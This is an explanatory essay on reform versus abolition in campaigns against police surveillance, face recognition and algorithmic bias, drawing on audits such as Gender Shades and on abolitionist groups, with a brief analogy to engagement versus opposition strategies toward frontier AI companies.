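# Reform or abolition in technology movements, and engagement or opposition in AI safety

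## What reform, abolition and "non-reformist reform" mean

Reform and abolition are two responses to a technology or institution that does harm. Reformers try to change how people use it and accept that it will continue. Abolitionists try to end it and build something else that meets the need its defenders cite. Campaigns over slavery and prisons have long faced this choice, and in recent years it has divided campaigners against police surveillance, the abuse of personal data and discriminatory software.

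People who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe now have a similar dispute. Some choose engagement. They work in, advise or negotiate with frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models and include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Others choose opposition and try to slow or stop those companies through outside pressure. People in the field often call these approaches the "inside game" and the "outside game".

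### The movements against harmful technology

Privacy campaigners want limits on the personal information that companies and governments collect and share. One of their standard examples is Cambridge Analytica, a voter-profiling firm that took data on millions of Facebook users without their permission and used it to target advertisements for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. Anti-surveillance campaigners concentrate on the state, especially the police. Campaigners for algorithmic justice oppose discrimination and unaccountable power in automated decisions. A central case for them is a 2016 ProPublica investigation, which found that an algorithm used in criminal courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. The movements overlap a good deal, because all of them have reason to object when a police department buys a biased prediction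 tool. Abolitionists call such tools carceral technology, meaning technology used to police, imprison or monitor people for punishment.

Technology companies answered much of this criticism with ethics principles, ethics teams and advisory boards, whose growth Green (2021) traces in *Technology Ethics in Action*. Of 36 prominent statements of AI principles, two date from 2014 and sixteen from 2018. Critics coined "ethics-washing" for the practice of adopting the language of ethics to defuse criticism and hold off regulation while committing to little. Abolitionists often share this suspicion, which is why they consider both a reform's direct results and its effect on the institution's standing.

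### From Gorz to prison abolition

The Austrian-French social theorist André Gorz set out the idea of a non-reformist reform in *A Strategy for Labor*, published in French in 1964 and in English in 1967 (Democracy Uprising, *André Gorz and the Path Between Reform and Revolution*, 2021). Socialists at the time were arguing over whether to win improvements within capitalism or work to overthrow it. Gorz thought that some improvements could also help to overthrow it. According to Jacobin's *André Gorz's Non-Reformist Reforms Show How We Can Transform the World Today* (2021), such a reform brings an immediate gain and also builds a movement's strength for a wider struggle, which Gorz expected to end in revolutionary change.

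For example, a pay rise that managers grant on their own terms gives workers more money but no more power. If workers win the right to inspect the company's accounts, they gain less money at first, but they can use what they learn in later disputes. The pay rise may still matter more to a family that cannot pay its rent, and this tension between immediate relief and future power is present in every version of the idea.

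Prison abolitionists developed a similar distinction of their own. The Norwegian sociologist Thomas Mathiesen worked with prisoners' pressure groups in Scandinavia, and his *Politics of Abolition* (1974) combined a theory of political action with an account of prison strikes in Sweden and Norway. He separated positive reforms, which improve the prison and so help to entrench it, from negative reforms, which take away something the prison system relies on. The two kinds could overlap in practice. The Norwegian organisation KROM fought for prisoners' right to work with outside groups, a negative reform because it broke the authorities' control over contact with the outside world. The results included visits, furloughs and private telephone calls, which also made prison life more bearable. Mathiesen did not expect prisons to disappear in his lifetime, and he later described abolitionism as a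 stance, the attitude of saying "no".

American abolitionists added race to the argument. The philosopher and activist Angela Davis, endorsing the later edition, Mathiesen's *The Politics of Abolition Revisited*, wrote that the rise of a global prison industrial complex had compelled critics of prisons to address race and gender as well as class. Abolitionists use "prison industrial complex" to mean the linked government and business interests that they believe keep policing and imprisonment growing. Mariame Kaba, an organiser and educator, has done much to explain the abolitionist position to a wide public. Jewish Currents' *The Collective Work of Abolition* describes the goal in her writing as a world without policing, imprisonment or surveillance.

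This position differs from impatient reformism in its diagnosis of the problem. *An Abolitionist Horizon for (Police) Reform* (Akbar, 2020) opens with the organiser Rachel Herzing telling a Los Angeles audience in November 2014, months after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, that activists used to believe better policing would free them from police violence. Better training or equipment might cure the violence if it is a fault in an institution that otherwise works, but if it is part of how the institution ordinarily works, the same spending produces more of it. Most disputes between reformers and abolitionists depend on which of these descriptions is true, and a reader who accepts the first will find many abolitionist objections puzzling.

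Abolitionists can still support some partial measures. The legal scholar Southerland, in *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, quotes Kaba rejecting the idea that people must choose one camp: "I don't know anybody who is an abolitionist who doesn't support some reforms." Kaba distinguishes people whose end goal is reform from those whose long-term goal is abolition. Campaigners can therefore support the same bill while disagreeing about its purpose. Her test for a partial measure is whether it makes the system harder to dismantle later.

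Southerland takes a position between them. He accepts the abolitionist warning that laws giving city councils oversight of police surveillance can make surveillance tools look legitimate, but he thinks campaigners can still use those laws as a ratchet towards abolition. Abolitionists often argue against working through law by quoting the poet Audre Lorde's line that "the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house". Ruth Wilson Gilmore, an abolitionist scholar, points to the apostrophe in "master's". In her reading, the problem is that the tools belong to the master, so it matters who owns and controls them.

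Some scholars sympathetic to abolition doubt that the category of non-reformist reform is useful. *Reforming Abolition*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, accepts that the line between abolition and reform is blurry and suggests that this may even help. It argues that most abolitionists want to reform something and disagree mainly about what. The article rejects non-reformist reform as a way to tell abolitionists from milder reformers. The objection has force because Gorz's definition depends on predicting whether a law will strengthen the movement that won it, and nobody can know that on the day the law passes.

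### Questions for sorting reforms

*Making Our Demands Both Practical and Visionary*, from Democracy Uprising, notes that Gorz's definition is ambiguous enough to invite debate over which demands qualify. Activists have tried to make the prediction less of a guess by writing lists of questions to put to any proposed measure. The best known comes from Critical Resistance (2022), the prison abolition organisation that Herzing co-founded. Its chart on policing has four questions: does the measure reduce funding to police, challenge the notion that police increase safety, reduce the tools, tactics and technology police have, and reduce the scale of policing? British and Irish organisers made their own version, Abolitionist Futures' *Defund the police* (2020), during the Black Lives Matter protests.

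Body cameras fail on all four counts in the chart. They cost money, they give officers another surveillance tool, and their advocates assume that policing done properly keeps people safe. Officers can also switch them off. More training fails for much the same reasons, and training officers to handle mental health crises widens the range of problems that cities hand to the police. The group also criticises civilian review boards, panels of residents that examine complaints against officers. It argues that they treat abuse as exceptional, that some become invested in the existence of the force they oversee, and that no board has ever had the power to take away police tools despite more than fifty years of organising. Measures that pass the chart's test include a smaller police force, a cap on overtime pay and the withdrawal of pensions from officers involved in excessive force.

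The chart does not cover face recognition, software that compares a face in a photograph or video with a database of images and returns likely matches. Applying the four questions to three possible measures shows how the method works and where it is hard to apply. The measures are a more accurate version of the software, a rule that officers must get a warrant (a judge's permission, based on evidence) before each search, and a city ban on police use.

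| Does the measure... | More accurate software | Warrant rule | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| reduce police funding? | No | No | Only if the city cuts the budget too |
| challenge the idea that policing brings safety? | No | No | Depends on the argument for it |
| reduce police tools? | No | Partly | Yes |
| reduce the scale of policing? | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |

More accurate software most clearly fails the four questions. The city pays for the upgrade and for testing, and officers get a better tool that they have good reason to use more often. The upgrade also suggests that error was the whole problem. Yet it could spare an innocent person an arrest on a false match. None of the four questions accounts for that benefit, because they cover the size and standing of the police and leave out the harm a given resident suffers this year. A reformer would consider this a serious omission. An abolitionist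 would reply that the same accuracy will help the police find people they should not be looking for at all.

A warrant rule is harder to classify. Police keep the software, so on a strict reading they lose no tool, but they may run far fewer searches if judges refuse requests or the paperwork deters officers. If judges approve nearly every request, the rule changes little and gives each search a court's authority. The effect depends on how many requests police make and how many of them judges approve, which nobody knows when the city adopts the rule. It also depends on how the rule is drafted. A rule that limited searches to a few serious crimes and required police to publish their requests would directly reduce use of the software and give opponents material for their next campaign.

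The ban clearly removes a tool, but even here the other answers are uncertain. A police department that keeps the money can spend it on licence-plate readers. If campaigners win the ban by showing that the software misidentifies Black people, their case weakens as accuracy improves, whereas an argument against tracking people's movements at all would hold even if the software made no errors.

Whether the ban counts as abolition depends on what it is supposed to abolish. It ends police face recognition in that city, but to someone who wants to end policing it is a partial step, and so at most a non-reformist reform. Much confusion in these debates comes from people using "abolition" both for ending a tool and for ending an entire institution.

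### Co-optation and the outcomes of movements

Critics of an institution can also be co-opted, meaning that they are given recognition or a position without the change they sought. The concept owes most to the sociologist Philip Selznick, whose 1949 book *TVA and the Grass Roots* examined the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity agency that promised local people a part in its decisions. *Dusty Books?* (Hinings, Greenwood and Meyer, 2018) draws out a distinction between formal and informal co-optation that later writers often drop. In formal co-optation, an organisation publicly shares the symbols and administrative burdens of authority "without an actual transfer of power". In informal co-optation, it shares power quietly, because yielding openly to outside interests would look illegitimate. Powerful local interests diverted the Authority from its original goals.

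Selznick's finding implies that whether a group has a visible seat in an institution is weak evidence of how much influence it has. It also implies that outsiders who enter an institution sometimes change it, for better or worse. Co-optation can take decades and does not require bad faith. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (2005) follows the American community mediation movement, which volunteers began in the late 1970s as a local alternative to slow and costly courts. Over the next quarter-century, the movement became increasingly institutionalised and was co-opted to varying degrees through its dealings with the court system.

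The sociologist William Gamson treated co-optation as one of four possible outcomes of a protest campaign. In his 1975 book *The Strategy of Social Protest*, he studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and assessed acceptance and new advantages separately. A group gains acceptance when its opponents come to treat it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests. New advantages are gains for the people on whose behalf the group campaigns. The four outcomes depend on whether a group wins both, only one or the other, or neither. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) reviews the book and the long debate it started.

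| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **No acceptance** | Preemption | Collapse |

In preemption, the least familiar of the four, the authorities grant much of what a group wants but refuse to deal with the group, so it can win without getting credit. A campaign that judges itself by its meetings with officials will miss this kind of success and may mistake co-optation for progress.

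Gamson found that groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, and that centralised groups without internal factions did better than divided ones. Later researchers reanalysed his data with stronger statistical methods, and two of these reanalyses, published in 1979 and 1992, found that groups did better when they were not trying to displace their opponents. This is more discouraging for people who want to abolish a police department than for those who want to take one tool away from it. But groups that seek to remove their opponents are also asking for more, so we should expect them to succeed less often. Trade unions also made up a large share of the sample. In 1980 the sociologist Jack Goldstone concluded that organisation and tactics had no effect on success, and that broad national crises decided when groups won. If he was right, the quarrel over strategy matters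 less than either side believes, at least until a crisis comes.

Movements usually include several groups that affect each other. The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's militant groups do to its moderate ones.

### The analogy with AI safety

AI safety advocates seldom call themselves abolitionists, and few of them take their arguments from Gorz or the prison movement. The comparison between the two disputes is therefore an analogy that has to be tested against evidence, and the fit is probably loose. Police abolitionists start from harm that particular communities have already suffered, while people worried about AI catastrophe are mostly trying to prevent something that has not happened. Many opponents of the AI companies also want a temporary halt to development, or moratorium, often until rules exist. Someone who would let development resume under good rules is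 closer to a reformer than their protest tactics might suggest.

Critical Resistance's questions need rewording before they apply to an AI company. One might ask whether a measure reduces the money and computing power going into frontier models, or whether it challenges the belief that the companies building them are the right ones to make them safe. Gamson's two outcomes, acceptance and new advantages, apply more easily. A job on a company's safety team or a seat on its advisory board is a form of acceptance, while a delayed release or a binding law is a new advantage. Campaigners can get either outcome without the other.

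## The case for regulating surveillance and biased algorithms

In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, 36, after using face recognition to investigate a public lewdness incident in Manhattan. Williams is 6 feet 2, eight inches taller than the man they were looking for. He spent two days in custody, and prosecutors continued the case even after his lawyers told them of evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. The Legal Aid Society, which defended him, has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in five years, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

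People who want to regulate surveillance often begin with cases like this one. Williams needed protection in April 2025, and a campaign to end police face recognition might not have succeeded for years. A rule requiring officers to check a match against basic facts, such as a suspect's height and whereabouts, might have kept him out of a cell. Reformers can support such a rule without thinking well of the police, as long as they believe that people at risk gain more from partial protection now than from complete protection at some unknown date.

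They also expect legislators to pass limits more readily than bans. A ban takes away a tool that the police chief credits with catching violent criminals, while a disclosure law only requires the police to explain what they use, and few politicians want to defend secrecy. New York City's council passed a disclosure law in 2020, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act, which requires the police to publish their policies on surveillance tools.

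Disclosure also gives campaigners facts to use. In November 2026 the inspector general for New York's police reported that the department largely complied with the 2020 law but had gaps in its training, oversight and record-keeping on face recognition. The report included a Legal Aid letter describing Williams's case, which put his lawyers' complaint in an official document. But the report came six years after the law, and the police replied only that they were reviewing the findings. New York's record of acting on such reports is mixed. *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (McDonough, 2026) describes a follow-up in which the state comptroller found that the city had only partly carried out his 2023 recommendations on its use of AI.

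Finally, reformists argue that some uses do good. Police use face recognition to identify victims and find witnesses as well as suspects, and a ban would end those uses too. In a response to a British government consultation, the legal scholar Gikay (2026) proposed regulating each biometric technology in proportion to its benefits and risks. That approach makes sense only if the technologies have benefits, which many abolitionists doubt.

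### What data protection lets a person demand

Privacy campaigners have the longest experience with this kind of regulation. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare, worried about computer databases, proposed a code of fair information practices that barred organisations from keeping secret databases of personal records. People could find out what a record contained and how the organisation used it, and could correct mistakes. An organisation needed consent to use information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, and had to keep the data reliable and guard against misuse. Congress applied similar rules to federal agencies in 1974, and data protection laws in many countries grew from the same ideas.

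The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, is the best-known descendant. Britain kept a version of it after leaving the EU. Organisations need at least one of six lawful reasons, such as consent, to handle personal data. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, the applicant can get a copy of the data the bank holds about them, normally within a month, and have a wrongly recorded debt corrected. If the software made the decision alone, the applicant can usually ask for a person to review it. In some circumstances people can also have their data deleted. Regulators can fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

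Consent is the weakest part of this system. People agree to privacy notices they have not read, and nobody walking past a police camera can refuse. Police in the EU and Britain also work under separate data protection rules, which let them withhold information that might damage an investigation. Protection against the police therefore depends less on individuals' demands than on forces' legal duties and whether a regulator or court enforces them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, holds that face recognition does not operate in a "legal vacuum". It says any use of personal data must be "lawful, fair and proportionate" (ICO, 2025).

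Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, tested those duties in court after South Wales Police scanned his face with cameras in public places. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour, finding that the force gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, had not properly assessed the effect on people's data rights, and had not done enough to check its software for bias. The court did not ban police from using such cameras, and the force later resumed using them under revised rules.

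Regulation has since given the police legal cover as well as obligations. In 2025 the regulator published its first audit of police face recognition, covering the South Wales and Gwent forces. A police statement quoted by Computer Weekly welcomed the audit as "independent assurance" of how far the two forces were complying with the law. London's Metropolitan Police then won a court case over its own use of the technology, and its *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* presents the judgment as confirmation that the force is acting lawfully. Reformers can count both as successes, since the police now have written safeguards that a court can examine, but abolitionists will see the legitimacy that Critical Resistance warned reforms would bring.

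The audits still find many problems. By September 2026 the regulator had made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least in part (Winson, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). Compliance was better for live cameras than for searches of stored images (Infosecurity Magazine, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*). The prospect of scrutiny may sometimes be enough to prompt action. Essex Police had paused its live cameras over possible accuracy and bias problems before the auditors arrived (ICO, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). But accepting a recommendation takes little effort, so the number accepted is a poor guide to how much officers have changed what they do.

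### The Gender Shades audits

Campaigners for algorithmic justice have relied more on measurement, and the audit that did the most to make their case was *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that the usual test images hid errors on darker skin. In two widely used collections, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin.

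They built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries where women held a large share of seats. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point medical classification. The researchers grouped the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker, then ran every portrait through the products in April and May 2017. The table gives the percentage of faces each product got wrong.

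| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

A customer who saw only the last column might have bought any of the products. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the portraits but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. Poor photographs from some countries could have explained this, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose parliament had good portraits of people with a wide range of skin types. The pattern held, and Microsoft's product made errors there only on darker-skinned women. They cautioned that skin colour itself may not be fully responsible, because it may be correlated with face shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data.

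The follow-up, *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019), tested whether publishing the results had any effect. The researchers had sent the findings to the three companies in December 2017, about two months before naming them publicly. In August 2018 they ran the portraits again and found that all three had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. IBM only halved its gap, from 34.4 points to 16.7.

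Buolamwini and Raji also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. These results fit the idea that public naming pushed the three companies in the first audit to act, and naming several competitors at once probably helped. They don't prove it, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and the three named companies might have improved anyway. Still, those three fixed a good part of the problem within months, so it is hard to argue that a fix was technically out of reach.

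### What an audit cannot change

The improvement was in guessing someone's sex, which is a different task from recognising who they are, and progress on one need not carry over to the other. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the disparities remain in NIST's latest results.

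Fixing bias can also create a privacy problem. IBM responded to the audit partly by assembling a more diverse collection of faces from photographs that people had posted on Flickr. The uploaders had chosen licences that allowed reuse, but they could hardly have agreed to their photographs' later use in face recognition research. A privacy campaigner and an algorithmic justice campaigner could disagree about whether the dataset was a reform.

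In Britain, an audit conflicted more clearly with the interests of the people who use the software. Police forces there search a national database of more than 19 million custody photographs for faces that resemble a suspect's. The software scores each possible match for similarity and shows officers only those above a threshold. A lower threshold produces more leads and more mistakes.

The National Physical Laboratory tested this software for the government and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and placed their pictures among about 180,000 custody images. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then searched for people who were not in the collection, so any match above the threshold was wrong. At a threshold of 0.8, the software returned a false match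 in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software found the right person only 91.9% of the time. False matches put people whose custody photographs are in the database at risk, since they may become suspects in crimes they had nothing to do with.

Police chiefs had known about the bias for more than a year before the government published these figures. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs learned of it from a review in September 2024, and that the National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce it. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, as the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The council reversed its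 decision the next month. Some of the lost leads were probably genuine, especially where the suspect's image was blurred, but the police have not published enough to show how many.

In ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the regulator's deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told her office about the bias, despite regular contact with the government and police. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people police questioned by mistake. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, pointed out that a trained user and an investigating officer look at every possible match. It has also bought a replacement algorithm that it says can run without significant differences between groups.

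An audit can therefore show that a system treats people unequally and embarrass a company that has competitors, but it cannot make a police force accept fewer leads. That takes a legal limit on the threshold, or a regulator with the information and the will to impose one. The British episode supports stronger regulation at least as much as it counts against regulation, because no statute set the threshold and the body that might have objected did not know.

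### The argument against bans, and the reply

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy institute in Washington, made the fullest case against prohibition soon after the police killing of George Floyd. Its *Banning Facial Recognition Will Not Advance Efforts at Police Reform* (2020) considers the main proposals for changing the police and concludes that a ban would help none of them. A city that abolishes its police department, it argues, does not need a ban. A city that wants fewer officers can manage with fewer if it uses software that speeds up investigations. A city that wants better police standards can set them for face recognition too, by requiring accurate software, public disclosure and controls on surveillance of political events.

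ITIF also argued that a ban would slow the release of body camera footage, because police use related software to blur faces. Its strongest argument is that a city that bans the software still has biased identification by witnesses and officers, because people are often bad at recognising strangers, particularly those of another race. ITIF wrote that the best algorithms were far more accurate than people and showed "undetectable" differences between groups.

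Some of these arguments are weaker now than when they were made. ITIF called most concerns about the technology "hypothetical", which is hard to defend after Williams's arrest and the other cases Legal Aid has seen. The best algorithms may be very good, but British police spent years using one that was not the best and then chose a setting that made its bias worse. The staffing argument holds only if a city responds to faster investigations by shrinking its police force, when the police could just as easily investigate more people. These objections don't undermine the comparison with human witnesses, which advocates of a ban seldom answer directly.

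Their main reply is the abolitionist objection that even error-free software would be too dangerous in police hands. Guariglia (2025) takes this position for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, and the Minnesota campaign Safety Not Surveillance argues it at more length in *Why Ban Facial Recognition?*. The campaign adds that technology changes faster than the law, that city governments often lack the expertise to write good safeguards, and that existing methods can achieve the same benefits. It also cites the Gender Shades error rates as evidence of false identification. This stretches the study, which tested gender classification.

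The campaign's best evidence concerns whether officers obey rules at all. Minnesota's legislative auditor estimated in 2013 that more than half of the 11,000 law enforcement users of the state's driver database had made questionable searches in a single year. Given that record, advocates of a ban see little reason to trust officers with a search engine for faces. Reformers can draw the opposite lesson, because an official audit exposed the searches, and one police officer whose record colleagues had looked up sued several agencies and received more than $1 million in settlements.

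## The case for abolishing police surveillance technology

Officers broke the rules in the Minnesota searches, but abolitionists worry at least as much about what officers do within the rules. They believe American police exist to control Black people and the poor, so a surveillance tool does harm when police use it, even if it works as designed. In their view, better accuracy makes the tool more harmful, and public review gives it official approval. Campaigners who spend years winning and staffing reviews also have less time to work on ending its use.

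Most reformers do not accept that the purpose of policing is control, and without that claim the argument about accuracy is much weaker. The arguments about review can still hold without it, because someone who values the police may think that a review with no real power is worse than no review.

### What the tools are for

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition formed in 2011 to oppose surveillance by the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). It is based in Skid Row, a poor and heavily policed district where many people are homeless. Reformers at the time wanted better rules for national security surveillance, so that police would stop singling out Muslims. The coalition recalls in *Data-Driven Policing* that it objected because such rules would leave police free to watch anyone whose behaviour they found suspicious, so equal treatment would have meant more surveillance.

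Abolitionists use history to support their claim about the purpose of policing. In 1713 New York's Common Council required enslaved people over 14 to carry a lit lantern after dark. The artist and scholar Hiba Ali follows the surveillance historian Simone Browne in treating the lantern as an early surveillance device. The Carceral Tech Resistance Network, which connected local groups fighting police technology, also argues in Carceral Tech Resistance Network's *why* (2020) that the history of these tools began before algorithms. If policing has had the same purpose for three centuries, removing errors from its latest software will not change that purpose.

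Sarah T. Hamid co-founded the network in 2018, and it had at least 76 member groups at its height, according to EFF's *Sarah Hamid*. She dislikes the usual complaint that surveillance is creepy and affects everyone, because it hides who gets hurt. In an interview quoted in University of Baltimore School of Law's *Abolitionist Movements*, she said that surveillance technologies are violent, so "the goal can't be to just make them a little less intrusive".

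In *Race After Technology* (2019), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin coined the phrase "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow segregation laws, for technologies that reproduce discrimination while seeming fairer than what they replaced. She explained that this apparent fairness can make software harder to fight than a prejudiced officer. An officer who would otherwise have to defend stopping someone on a hunch can point to a computer's score instead.

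Governments have often used surveillance for racial control, but that history does not show that control is a police department's only purpose today. The detectives who watch protesters may also look for kidnapped children. Abolitionists reply that people should judge an institution by its results. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Prediction and Punishment* (2024), Dasha Pruss and Petra Molnar say that crime-prediction systems do the most harm to people of colour, immigrants, disabled people and the poor. Reformers see the same unequal harm as a reason for stricter rules.

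### Why better accuracy can do more harm

The Gender Shades audit treated errors on darker faces as the problem. Some Black technologists had questioned this view before the audit appeared. Hassein (2017), in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, argued that Black people had little to gain from being easier for such software to recognise, given who would use it, and that poor recognition might even give them some temporary cover from the state.

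Facial recognition errors protect people from surveillance only when the software fails to find a face. When it confuses two faces, it can put an innocent person in jail. A stronger argument against improving accuracy is that police may trust the software more and use it more often. Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches a year and 5% return a false match, or 50 in total. If an upgrade cuts the rate to 0.5% but officers run 10,000 searches, there are still 50 false matches. There are also many more correct matches, and abolitionists object to many of those too.

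Albert Fox Cahn, who founded a New York privacy group, wrote in *Expand the School Ban, End the Use of Facial Recognition* that when facial recognition matches faces correctly, police can identify everyone at a protest or religious service from one photograph. He thought a warrant requirement would not be enough and called for a complete ban.

The accuracy of face recognition also depends on equipment. Real Life's *The Bones We Leave Behind*, by the researcher Os Keyes, traces the technology's improvement to better cameras. In 2010 the best algorithm had a 15% false-positive rate on pictures from uncontrolled conditions. By 2018 researchers were reporting accuracy of 98% or more, largely because software could combine frames from high-resolution video and build a three-dimensional model of the face. A city that wants this accuracy often has to buy a network of cameras and store the footage,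 which police can use for other kinds of surveillance.

Making datasets fairer can similarly extend surveillance. According to an essay published by the AI Now Institute, people collecting face scans approached Black homeless people in Los Angeles and Atlanta and paid them with five-dollar Starbucks gift cards. The essay uses the scholar Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's term "predatory inclusion" for programmes that bring marginalised people in and leave them worse off.

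Data for Black Lives, a movement of activists, organisers and mathematicians, has combined the bias and abolitionist arguments. In *Amazon is selling facial recognition software to the police*, it warned that police would probably use the product most on Black people, whom the software was also most likely to misidentify, and it refused to let a technology company "fuel the incarceration machine". The bias argument, like any argument based on error rates, weakens once a company fixes the software.

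Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum had this risk in mind when they called solving bias a "seductive diversion" in December 2018. They argued that it turns a social problem into a technical one, which suits the companies that build the systems. cApStAn's *Is solving bias in artificial intelligence distracting us from the real issues?* quotes the questions they wanted people to ask instead, beginning with "Should we be building these systems at all?" Powles and Nissenbaum also wanted accountability from outside the companies and the power to stop systems whose social costs are too high. Their position is milder than the coalition's because it would still allow some systems to be approved.

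The accuracy argument is the most original part of the abolitionist case, but it is easy to take too far. DNA testing also made police better at identifying people, and it has freed wrongly convicted prisoners. Whether a more accurate technology helps or harms people depends on what police use it for, whether defendants can use it too, and how cheaply police can use it on people they do not suspect of anything.

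### How reform can help the police

Shakeer Rahman, a lawyer who organises with the Los Angeles coalition, and the criminologist Brendan McQuade call review procedures "police bureaucracy" in CounterPunch's *Police Bureaucracy and Abolition* (2020). Their main example is New York's disclosure law, under which the police write the policy for each tool and the public gets 45 days to comment. The police must consider the comments but need not change anything, and they can then say that the community had its chance.

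Hamid Khan, the coalition's founder, and Pete White, who runs an anti-poverty group in Skid Row, described a similar consultation in early 2021. They said that more than 98% of commenters opposed the LAPD's proposed face recognition policy, and that the department adopted it anyway. The commenters were not a representative sample of the city, but their comments had no visible effect, and the consultation became part of the policy's official history. Southerland, by contrast, believes that campaigners can use oversight laws to get rid of tools.

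Abolitionists also point out that reformers proposed some of the tools they now want to regulate. In 2014 the Vera Institute, a criminal justice reform non-profit, and a federal agency published a report that presented predictive policing as a new paradigm and praised an LAPD programme called LASER. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition says police officials later quoted the report to defend LASER. The LAPD eventually dropped both LASER and PredPol, which was marketed as software that could predict where crime would happen. It then announced "Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing", whose stated aims included accountability.

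This is good evidence that police can use the language of reform for their own purposes. It is weaker evidence that reformers caused the tools to return, because an abolitionist campaign ended LASER and PredPol and the police still replaced them. No one has measured how much effort reform diverts from abolition, either. Many people who would speak at a hearing about cameras would never join a campaign to end policing, so abolitionists would not have had their time anyway.

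### The Algorithmic Ecology

When campaigners fight a single surveillance programme, Rahman says in LSE's *Stop LAPD Spying Coalition*, officials agree that it was bad and come back with something "designed to be more durable". The coalition therefore worked with Free Radicals, a group founded by disillusioned science students, to develop a way to see what surrounds each tool. *The Algorithmic Ecology* (Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and Free Radicals, 2020) presents it as a diagram that campaigners can redraw for their own city.

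The users start with an algorithm and work outwards. Broken Pencil's *cut along the black lines* includes the questions of who created it, who wrote the code, who benefits, and which ideologies it upholds. In PredPol's case, academics at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the software with the LAPD and then founded a company to sell it. The university was an early "lead investor", according to Architecture of Surveillance's *Predpol*. The company later renamed itself Geolitica and became part of SoundThinking, which also sells the gunshot detector ShotSpotter.

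The method changed what the coalition noticed in Skid Row. PredPol used crime reports to mark places for police attention, and the coalition found that PredPol's map had marked the area around Skid Row but not Skid Row itself. Members traced this to crime reports from property owners, developers and new residents at the district's edges. An auditor who tested only the software might have found that it predicted those reports quite well. The coalition wanted to know who was making them, and its members went on to study business associations, evictions and the city's redevelopment. Dozens of them read public records together for a year or two before making any claims, and the work led to *Automating Banishment* (2021).

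Oulmane reports in *Exposing Algorithmic Ecologies* that other groups have used the diagram against gang databases, bail policies and the data company Palantir. The diagram gives a campaign more places to apply pressure. For example, students can embarrass a university that invests in police software even when the police ignore them. But the diagram does not show how important each link is, so a small group still has to decide which one to attack. If the target is the whole ecosystem, it is hard to say when a campaign has succeeded.

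### Whether banning one tool counts as abolition

Abolitionists disagree about bans on a single technology. Alexis Takahashi of Free Radicals told Oulmane that any technology can serve policing while policing exists, so abolishing carceral technology means abolishing police and prisons. Ali sees city bans on face recognition as steps that will work only alongside that larger change. Chicago abolitionists campaigned against ShotSpotter after an officer killed 13-year-old Adam Toledo in 2021. In *Up Against the Firewall*, they reject new rules on police foot chases but defend the campaign against ShotSpotter as a way to prevent more deaths.

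Keyes supports bans and explains how they can fail. San Francisco banned police face recognition but was much more lenient about the cameras and databases that supply it. If a later council lifts such a ban, police can run the software on old footage and identify people who thought they were safe. Keyes wants cities to take down the cameras and unplug the servers as well. On this view, a ban is more abolitionist the harder it is to reverse, which is a more useful test than whether it ends policing.

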